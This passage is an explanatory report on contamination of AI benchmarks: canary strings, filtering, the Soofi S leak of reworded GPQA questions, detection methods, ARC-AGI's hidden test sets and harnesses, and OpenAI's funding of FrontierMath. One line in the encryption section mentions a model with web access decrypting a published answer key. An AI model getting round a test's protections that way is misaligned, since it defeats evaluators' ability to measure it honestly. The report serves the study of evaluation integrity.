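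A training pipeline filters out marked files by searching each document for the identifier and discarding any that contain it. The search has to come before the pipeline splits long documents, because a piece from the bottom of a file won't contain a string placed at the top. The developer doesn't need to have a list of the questions or know which benchmark a file belongs to. Many makers of later benchmarks therefore included BIG-bench's string in their own, so that a developer filtering on the original would drop their files too.

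### Asking a model for the string

Outsiders can't see the training data of most commercial models, but they can ask a model for the string and compare its reply with the published one. With a base model, which only continues text and hasn't been trained as a chatbot, they can type the beginning of the string and let the model finish it. They have to make sure the model isn't looking the string up online. Someone who tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B began with Meta's chatbot, found that it was searching the web, and switched to another site.

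A correct answer is almost certainly not luck. The identifier has 32 digits with 16 possible values each, and the standard format fixes six of its 128 bits, which leaves about 5.3 × 10³⁶ possibilities. A trillion random guesses would have roughly a 2 in 10²⁵ chance of including the right one. Even if the tester supplies the first 16 digits, the chance of guessing the rest in one try is below one in 10¹⁸.

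The string must therefore have been in the model's training data, but the test questions may not have been, because people also quote the string in posts about AI testing. For this reason, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* concludes only that Google did not filter it out aggressively enough. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models memorised passages word for word only after repeated exposure. A model may thus memorise a string that appears in hundreds of files without memorising any of the questions in them.

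A wrong answer is even weaker evidence, because a developer may have trained on copies that lacked the string. The wording of the request can also change the result. The person who tested Llama found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini described a non-existent benchmark when asked about "BIG-BENCH", but usually recognised "BIG-bench".

Evidence other than the canary string also suggests that GPT-4 was trained on BIG-bench data. Jacovi and colleagues note that OpenAI found the benchmark too compromised to use. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* reports that in a trial of 19 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-4's base version reproduced large portions of the code for several, including one on simple arithmetic.

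For other models, the published evidence is mostly that they can reproduce the string. Testers obtained it from Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In November 2025, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reliably produced it, and inferred that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That may be true, but the string alone can't prove it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced the string.

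### Filtering on the string or on the questions

Google chooses not to filter on canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini, replying to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, said that Google instead removes text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the string is present. The commenter considers this the stronger method but would use both.

The post argues that Google's method is weaker and might miss, for example, benchmarks that Google never thought to exclude, transcripts of models working through test questions, and a discussion among ornithologists of a test question about hummingbirds. The commenter replies that searching for questions should catch the last two. The ornithologists' discussion is also a poor argument for the string, since they would have no reason to paste it there. The first example is much better, because a developer can't search for questions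 from a benchmark it has never heard of.

| Document | Search for the string | Search for question text |
|---|---|---|
| Original test file | Finds it | Finds it, if the developer has the questions |
| File from an obscure benchmark that includes BIG-bench's string | Finds it | Misses it |
| Copy of the questions without the string | Misses it | Finds it, if the developer has the questions |
| Marked post that describes a question without quoting it | Finds it | Misses it |
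| Unmarked paraphrase or translation | Misses it | Usually misses it |

The two searches miss different documents, so a developer that wants clean results should run both. Apart from test data, filtering out documents that contain the string removes little more than a few blog posts about AI testing.

Outsiders know little about what most developers do. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that it filters on canary strings, which makes it harder to explain how Claude Opus 4.5 learned BIG-bench's string. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of just nine reported how much test data was in the training data.

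Even a published check can be hard to interpret. OpenAI checked GPT-4 by searching its training data for three random 50-character pieces of each test question. *SciLitLLM* (2024) reports that the search flagged 73% of a US history exam and 39% of the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, but that GPT-4's scores barely changed when OpenAI left out the flagged questions. This is only partly reassuring, because the flagged questions may have been harder or easier than the rest, and the search can miss a question that somebody has slightly altered. Meta's check on Llama 2, which looked for matching runs of words, also did poorly in experiments described in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024).

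Developers may also train on a benchmark's official practice questions, which is legitimate but changes what the score means. OpenAI mixed the training portions of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, into GPT-4's training data. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) advises readers to treat the GSM8K score as falling between a test of general ability and the result of training for that benchmark.

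### The reworded GPQA questions

Rewording can defeat both kinds of search, as happened with a German model released in July 2026. The test was GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who have or are studying for a PhD in the relevant field get 65% right, while skilled non-experts get 34%, even with more than half an hour of web access on average. The hardest 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond, became a standard test for leading models.

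The German model, Soofi S, comes from a consortium of research institutes and companies. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) describes how test questions got into its training data. The team had built a dataset called QA-base by rewording practice questions from 25 benchmarks, to teach the model the format of such tests. GPQA has no practice questions, and all its test material is in one set on the website Hugging Face, which labels such a set "train" by default. The team's software selected data by that label, so reworded versions of the test questions, in English and German, went into the training data.

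QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data in the second of three training phases. During that phase, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or about 22 more correct answers out of 198. The team saw nothing unusual because the rise was gradual and the score on HumanEval, a coding test that was not part of the leak, rose 18.3 points over the same period. These figures don't show how many of the extra correct answers came from the leak.

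Outsiders found the reworded questions soon after the release because the consortium had published QA-base. The team then discovered the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which it had used to evaluate the model. It withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared, and published a corrected dataset. Project members argue that the episode shows the value of openness, and they have a good case, since outsiders could not have found the questions in a secret dataset. The Decoder also reports that the company Ellamind confirmed the model's results using test data it had withheld. Ellamind belongs to the consortium, so the check was not independent.

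The team now checks each practice set against a list based on the benchmarks' original publications, which addresses the cause of the leak. It also searches the final training data for runs of words from its tests. That search might well have missed this leak, because the software had reworded the questions. A canary string would have helped only if the software had checked GPQA's files for it before rewording them.

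Unmarked rewordings also occur without any such mistake. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls training text "soft contamination" if it has the same meaning as a test question but different wording. The researchers found high rates of it in the training data of Olmo 3, an open American model. They searched all of the fine-tuning data, which developers use to adapt a trained model, but only 1% of the much larger pretraining data. *Soft contamination*, a web version of the study, puts the total searched at about 260 gigabytes of text. The search was possible only because Olmo's makers publish their training data.

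### Passwords and encryption

Some organisers encrypt their test files and publish the key, as Jacovi and colleagues recommend. GPQA's makers offered a password-protected archive and published the password. OpenAI released BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web, in encrypted form with the means to decrypt it. Encryption is meant to stop programs that collect web pages in bulk, but Soofi's software was written to load GPQA as a dataset, so it received readable questions. Encryption is also less secure when the model taking the test can use the web, and one model with web access has decrypted a published answer key.

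Jacovi and colleagues also warn about less obvious copies. Websites that host datasets often display the contents in a viewer, which puts the questions back on the open web. Researchers print example questions in papers to show how they instructed a model, and others reuse those examples. Jacovi and colleagues advise replacing such examples regularly and would let hosting sites display only a few questions that have already leaked.

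Two of their recommendations concern unpublished tests. Organisers should refuse to test a commercial model unless its developer lets them exclude their questions from training. OpenAI began offering this option for some uses of its API in March 2023, but the option did not cover questions typed into ChatGPT. Organisers should also avoid questions whose answers are already online. Encrypting film reviews, for example, achieves little if the same reviews and their star ratings are on a public website. If organisers do take a question from the web, they should publish its source page so that others can check the page for hints.

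They also propose a strict rule for deciding what has leaked. Researchers should assume that a training program collected any file it could have, and treat a model as contaminated if its developer trained it on a contaminated model's output. The second part has become hard to apply because so many developers now train on text written by other models. Followed literally, it would rule out most public tests for most current models.

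### How much a leak adds to a score

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak by causing one deliberately. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026). They trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. The models were tiny by current standards, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and could solve almost none of the problems without having seen the test in training.

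Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply, and the most contaminated models got nearly everything right. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak would normally add.

Even one copy had a measurable effect, however. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how badly each model predicted the published solutions, word by word. They fitted the formula

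*L* = *E* + *C*₀ × *C*^(−α)

where *L* is the prediction error, *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *C*₀ and α are fitted constants. *E* is the error that would remain after unlimited training. It was 3.59 for models trained on clean text and 0.03 for those trained on 316 copies. Almost every model trained on even a single copy had an error below 3.59, so by this formula no amount of clean training could have matched it. The estimate extends a curve far beyond five small models, so it is better evidence that a single copy leaves a trace than of how much computation the copy is worth.

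The higher scores depended on exact wording. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the largest model scored no more than 0.04%, however many copies it had trained on.

Long solutions are also harder to recite. A model that gets each token (a word or part of a word) right 99% of the time has an 86% chance of completing a 15-token solution but only a 2% chance of completing one of 400 tokens. Real models' predictions, however, improve as the solution goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the error on the *t*-th token usually follows a constant plus a term that shrinks as *t*^(−α), with α fitted separately. The chance of finishing falls exponentially with length if the constant is above zero, but if it is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the total error stays limited and the model can recite even very long solutions.

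Randomness disrupts this recitation. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies, but only by a factor of about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of the leak. An evaluator might use temperature as a rough test for memorised solutions, though a model thousands of times larger may not react the same way.

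Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, ran a more realistic experiment at the French research institute Inria. They had trained French-English models with up to 24 billion parameters, which wrote well but scored poorly on benchmarks, and then continued training them on data that included the test sets. The models' scores became competitive, and their writing got moderately worse. But even when test sets made up 75% of the added mix, the models beat other open models by only a reasonable margin. They also scored competitively on benchmarks outside the mix, which suggests that they had partly learned how to handle this kind of question.

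Godey and colleagues also describe how filtering can magnify a small leak. Developers use automatic filters to select the best-written or most informative web pages, and leaked test questions tend to score very highly on these filters. If a filter keeps the top tenth of all text and every leaked question is in that tenth, the questions become ten times as common in the training data.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), a University of Florida study, tested how much a leaked answer helps a model that has no other way of finding it. In each of 2,048 tasks, the model chose one of four values to complete a database query or a short Python program. The right choice depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small additions to a model's weights), one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the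 rest. Singh could then compare results on the same task with and without the leak.

The models scored about 25% without the fact, as expected from guessing, and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher with it. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gains, and changing the structure of the database or program still left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

The MATH experiment found no benefit after rewording, probably because solutions had leaked rather than short facts. A memorised solution helps only if the model starts reciting it, while a short fact remains useful however the question is worded. The answer to a GPQA question is more like a short fact. The size of Singh's gains doesn't carry over to other leaks, because each fact appeared 64 times in training and Singh ran the adapters at less than half strength.

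A fresh version of a public test gives a better idea of the effect on real models. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, cite a comparison in which some popular models, including some from the French company Mistral, lost up to 13% of their accuracy on an unpublished imitation of GSM8K. Small differences in difficulty between the two versions could explain some of that loss.

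### How reliable the detectors are

Outsiders who can't see the training data have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Many detectors measure the probability the model assigns to a text, assuming that text from its training data will score higher. Others give the model the first half of a question and check whether it can complete it.

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detection and tested three of the assumptions behind the methods. Detectors based on these assumptions could do about as badly as random guessing at telling whether a particular passage had been in a model's pretraining data. Some methods had seemed to work on Wikipedia articles about events before and after a model's training. Fu and colleagues cite later work suggesting that those detectors had picked up differences between older and newer articles instead of memorisation.

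Detecting a whole dataset is easier because many weak signals add up. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC, a method developed at the chip company Nvidia. It measures a model's confidence in a test item, then measures it again after showing the model another item from the same dataset. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the added example usually raises the model's confidence by showing it the style. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt recall, so confidence often falls. The contamination score is the percentage of items for which confidence falls, and about 100 items are enough for a stable estimate.

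CoDeC ranked datasets from a model's training data above unseen ones 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. But it might partly have been responding to the kind of text, because much of the training data consisted of ordinary documents, while the unseen data included recent news and benchmarks. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, including some the models had not trained on before, and every score rose above 90%.

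A high score still doesn't prove that a developer trained on the test. Zawalski and colleagues note that training on very similar data can also produce a high score, and some varied datasets score near 50% on models that have never trained on them. CoDeC is most useful for comparing several models on one benchmark, since a much higher score for one model is a reason to investigate it further. The method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which many commercial developers don't provide.

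### Tests that models could take but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose replacing the published text of a benchmark with a form that a model can answer but not learn from. They require that the original text be impractical to recover, that the model's answers be about the same as with the original questions, and that evaluators be able to convert the files for use with other models.

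The method works because a model needs a question's words to learn from it, but can answer it using only the numbers it computed while reading it, chiefly a store called the key-value cache. The organiser would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the cache and one further set of internal numbers, along with the answer in plain text. An evaluator would load the numbers into a model, which would continue as if it had just read the question.

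The text looks too easy to recover for the method to meet the first requirement. In the first layer of a standard language model, the numbers stored for each token depend only on that token and its position, so anyone with a copy of the anchor model could calculate them for every token in its vocabulary and look up the matches. The organiser would have to hide or alter that layer without changing the answers. Otherwise the method would keep out only programs that collect text automatically, which a password already does with almost no effort.

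Conversion between models is another difficulty. Al-Lawati and colleagues point to evidence that different models develop similar internal representations, and to methods that transfer adapters from one model to another, but a benchmark needs more precision than these provide. If conversion lowered one model's score by three points and another's by one, the leaderboard would reflect the conversion as well as the models' abilities. Evaluators would also need developers' help to load a cache into a commercial model, since the usual interfaces accept only text, images and similar input.

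Even if all this worked, readers could no longer find wrong answers by reading the questions, as they did with GSM8K. The proposal is worth researching, but for now an organiser would do better to encrypt the published questions, mark every file with a canary string, and keep a second, unpublished set for comparing scores.

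## The public, semi-private and private sets of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems, with both public tasks and two hidden sets. The researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it has not seen. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn any skill a person can. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, now runs the series.

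In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

| | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks | 100 tasks, added in 2024 | 100 tasks |
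| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,000 training and 120 evaluation tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |
| Main use | Practice and research | Testing commercial models | Deciding the prize contest |
| Who has seen it | Anyone | ARC Prize; the tasks also pass through developers' servers | ARC Prize and a few trusted partners |

### Matching the sets

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks were generally easier than its private ones, which made scores hard to compare. The organisers had also used the same 100 private tasks in four contests and disclosed about 10,000 scores on them, enough to risk adaptive overfitting.

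For ARC-AGI-2, the team tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and recorded how many people fully solved each one. It then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the three evaluation sets. The sets are therefore about equally hard for people, but not necessarily for AI. The team also gave the hidden sets priority for new tasks and left previously published tasks in the public set, so some models may have trained on public tasks before the test launched.

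ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, the model then has little new to adapt to, even though no hidden puzzle has leaked.

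ARC Prize believes that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a puzzle given to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with colours shown only as numbers. The model correctly noted that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material. But the public tasks use the same colour code, so the model's answer is not evidence that hidden tasks had leaked.

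Because the sets differ, a gap between public and hidden scores is hard to interpret. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The launch report describes the public games as easier, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did score higher on them, with 4.9% against 1.4%. In its current testing policy, however, ARC Prize treats the public games as harder and does not explain the change.

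### Why commercial models get the semi-private set

ARC Prize can reach the leading commercial models only through their developers' servers, so it tests them on the semi-private set and withholds the private set. It added the semi-private set for such tests, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024).

ARC Prize requires every developer it tests to promise not to store the prompts, a policy known as zero data retention. It also keeps web search off, since a model's searches could reveal the tasks. It accepts that some tasks may still leak over time, and aims to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. Secure enclaves, which hide prompts from the developer, could replace the promise with a technical barrier.

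Withholding the answers adds less protection to ARC-AGI than to the language test M-GATE, because ordinary people can solve ARC tasks. Volunteers tested by Chollet and colleagues took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete an ARC-AGI-2 task. At that pace, one person could work through a stored copy of all 120 semi-private tasks in under six hours.

Zero data retention can also conflict with a developer's security rules. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 under a policy that let the company keep customers' traffic for 30 days to defend against misuse. Some evaluators then withheld their private prompts, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Other customers also objected, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes a replacement that Anthropic said was as private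 as zero data retention.

The zero-data-retention requirement can lower a score. In February 2026, a system built by Johan Land led ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with 72.9% on the semi-private tasks, compared with 76.1% in Land's own run on the public tasks. Land (2026) reports in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* that the requirement reduced the system's accuracy in the official run.

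### The offline contest

An annual software-to-data contest on Kaggle ranks programs by their scores on the private set. The programs run without an internet connection, so they cannot call commercial models. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper about a program for solving ARC puzzles, reports that for ARC-AGI-2 a program has 12 hours to solve all 120 tasks, on either ordinary processors or four graphics chips. Google owns Kaggle, and ARC Prize also tests Google's models, so the security of the contest data depends partly on a developer whose models are being tested.

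In 2025, the contest's live leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private set. ARC Prize scored the private set only once, after the contest closed, and teams had to publish their code before they received the result. Repeated scoring therefore exposes the semi-private set instead of the private one. Teams submitted 15,154 entries that year, more than the estimated 10,000 scores disclosed in all four ARC-AGI-1 contests. To reduce overfitting, ARC Prize also changed how Kaggle reported scores.

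The best contest entry scored 24% on the private set. At the time, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6%. The hidden sets are about equally difficult, but the winning team, from Nvidia, used a small model that cost $0.20 per task, while Claude cost $2.20. The contest measures what researchers can achieve with open code and a small budget, so it gives little idea of what the strongest models can do.

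### The o3 result of December 2024

The semi-private set first drew wide attention when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 75.7% on that set, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. On the public evaluation tasks, o3 scored 82.8% and 91.5% respectively. These higher scores are only weak evidence of overfitting, because the public tasks were easier and a score on 100 tasks varies by about four points either way by chance.

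The debate was mostly about OpenAI's having trained this version on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. OpenAI gave no further details. The training was legitimate, since ARC Prize publishes those tasks to teach systems the format, and the semi-private tasks were still unpublished. But the test is supposed to measure how well a system adapts to something unfamiliar, and 300 examples make this kind of puzzle familiar. ARC Prize had not tested a version without the training, so it could not tell how much of the score was due to the training.

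The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that it was a different version from the preview, so the drop does not show how much the training mattered either. ARC Prize has since become stricter, and its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard is meant to discount, as far as possible, gains from preparing specifically for the test.

### Scores in late 2026

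By November 2026, the leading models scored at or near the maximum on all three versions of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the top five on ARC-AGI-2 score between 93.8% and 95.8%. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% to 100% in eight months.

ARC-AGI-3 rewards efficiency as well as success. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

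(*h*/*a*)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as people on a level gets 25% for it, and ARC Prize stops the model at five times as many. Later levels count for more. A model can earn a limited bonus for beating people on one level, which can offset a level where it needed more actions than they did, so a total of 100% does not mean it matched people on every level.

The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. A second harness, the provider adapter, uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain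 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter.

| Model | Result published in 2026 | Standard harness | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
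| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The ranking of models changes with the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points on the standard harness but trails it when each model's best score is compared.

The second harness followed a dispute with OpenAI, whose *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that changing two settings greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results. Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were not allowed but that general settings available to every API customer were fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This distinction is sensible because ordinary customers benefit from those settings too. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading, though, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*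 points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, achieved without it.

### What a verified score covers

A verified score for a commercial model means ARC Prize itself ran the model on the semi-private set, using published software. Each score comes from a single run, so it includes some luck. AI developers are among ARC Prize's donors, but under its policy they get no access to hidden tasks and cannot delay or change results. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a developer must stay out of decisions about it. Three outside academics review the policy but not each result.

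The policy does not include inspecting training data, so ARC Prize cannot certify that a model was never trained on similar puzzles or that its developer deleted the prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes only overall scores for the hidden sets, so outsiders cannot check the results for individual games. ARC Prize also does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

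ARC Prize does not always follow its written rules. Its policy caps the cost of any semi-private run at $10,000, but GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

For systems submitted by outside researchers, ARC Prize also checks that the public and semi-private scores agree to within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is very strict for sets of 120 tasks. If a system's true accuracy were 75% on both sets, chance alone would put its two scores more than 3 points apart over half the time. Land's gap of 3.2 points is therefore unremarkable, although it is just over the current limit.

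ARC Prize also checks whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows over time, which could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. A narrow gap is a weak sign of a leak for ARC-AGI-2, whose matched sets should show little gap to begin with. Any gap also shrinks when a model gets nearly everything right.

### Do private tests last longer?

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML 2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined whether keeping a test private delays saturation.

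They started with 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring and up-to-date leaderboards. They then added benchmarks from highly cited papers and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. The final sample had 60 benchmarks, of which 56 were public and four were private.

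To measure saturation, they compared the best score on each benchmark, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

*SE* is the standard error of the difference, the amount by which chance would typically move it. *S* is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are too similar to tell apart and close to 0 when they are well separated. The researchers calculated the error as if a test of *n* questions had only √*n*, to stop very large tests from dominating. On MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. Treating the test as having about 22 questions gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and *S* is 0.92.

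Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. Public and private benchmarks had similar values, and the researchers conclude that test makers should not rely on secrecy alone. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older and smaller tests were more saturated, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own.

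Four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. About 48% of the sample was highly saturated. If private benchmarks saturated at that rate, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four would be highly saturated, so even that result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The study is better evidence that private benchmarks can saturate than that they saturate as fast as public ones.

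ARC-AGI shows how quickly a benchmark can become saturated. Akhtar and colleagues named it among the expert-written benchmarks that remained unsaturated. But applying their formula to the top five ARC-AGI-2 scores of November 2026 gives a saturation index of about 0.96.

### Telling ability from leakage

The index does not show why scores are high. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if models have learned to do what the benchmark measures. If the hidden tasks have leaked, scores rise without a matching improvement on new tasks. Secrecy protects against leaks but not against practice on millions of similar puzzles, which builds a real skill that may not extend to other kinds of problem.

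The available evidence suggests that ARC-AGI-3 scores mainly reflect ability rather than memorisation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's jump to 30.2% to better logical reasoning. Recordings of GPT-6 Astra show it keeping compact notes on the objects, rules and unfinished plans in each game. With the provider adapter, it needed about half as many actions per level as people did. Memorising the games would also reduce the number of actions, but a model that had done so should not have depended so much on a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning.

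ARC Prize could test directly for leakage by running a leading commercial model on some of the 55 private games, which it has never used for commercial testing. If the model scored much lower on these than on the semi-private games, that would suggest the semi-private games had leaked. However, the private games used for the check would no longer be private, and the check would not detect practice on similar games, because such practice should raise both scores.

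## FrontierMath, a private test paid for by a developer

ARC Prize takes donations from AI developers but keeps its hidden tasks from them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gave OpenAI more access to FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI paid for the problems, owned them and could read most of the answers. Epoch did not mention OpenAI when it launched the test, and the public learned of the funding six weeks later, on the day OpenAI announced a record score.

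### The launch and the record

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the first problems, all previously unpublished. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson explained in *FrontierMath* (2024) that a specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Each answer is something definite, such as a whole number or a matrix, so that a program can check it, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. The answers are unusually worth protecting because a single leaked line can be enough to bypass days of work.

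When Epoch launched the test on 8 November 2024, none of the six leading models it had tried solved more than 2% of the problems, even though they could write and run code. The best models at the time scored above 90% on older public tests such as GSM8K. Epoch published five sample problems and kept the rest private.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI ran the test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that Epoch had no part in the evaluation, which used an earlier set of 180 problems. It suggests that OpenAI's results may differ from Epoch's because of the older problem set, better software around the model or more computing time.

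Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not say in the note who owned the problems or who could read them.

### What the contract allowed

A former Epoch contractor complained online that contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and The Decoder reports that most of them believed only Epoch would use their work. Someone who writes problems to help the public keep track of AI might well refuse to write them for an AI company.

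According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the benchmark's November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

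The contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch admitted that it had told only some of them. It promised to contact the mathematicians individually and to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started.

The clarification also corrected Besiroglu's apology, which had said that OpenAI had not seen the holdout, the part of the test reserved for independent checks. Epoch was still finishing this set of 50 problems, so nobody could have used it to check the December score. OpenAI would receive the questions, though not the solutions.

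OpenAI later paid for a harder group of 50 problems called Tier 4, and the original 300 became Tiers 1–3. For Tier 4, Epoch withheld some of the questions as well as the solutions. The table shows the arrangement described in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It leaves out 12 problems that Epoch had published.

| Private problems | Number | OpenAI has the questions | OpenAI has the solutions |
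|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, open to OpenAI | 237 | Yes | Yes |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, open to OpenAI | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No |

OpenAI had also agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Outsiders could not check whether it kept the promise, and would have struggled to check a written one. A ban on training also does not prevent adaptive overfitting, since a company could still score every draft of a model on the problems and keep the best one. OpenAI's Nat McAleese said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This is easier to believe because OpenAI's 180-problem set was dated 26 November, less than four weeks before the announcement.

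### A holdout the developer can read

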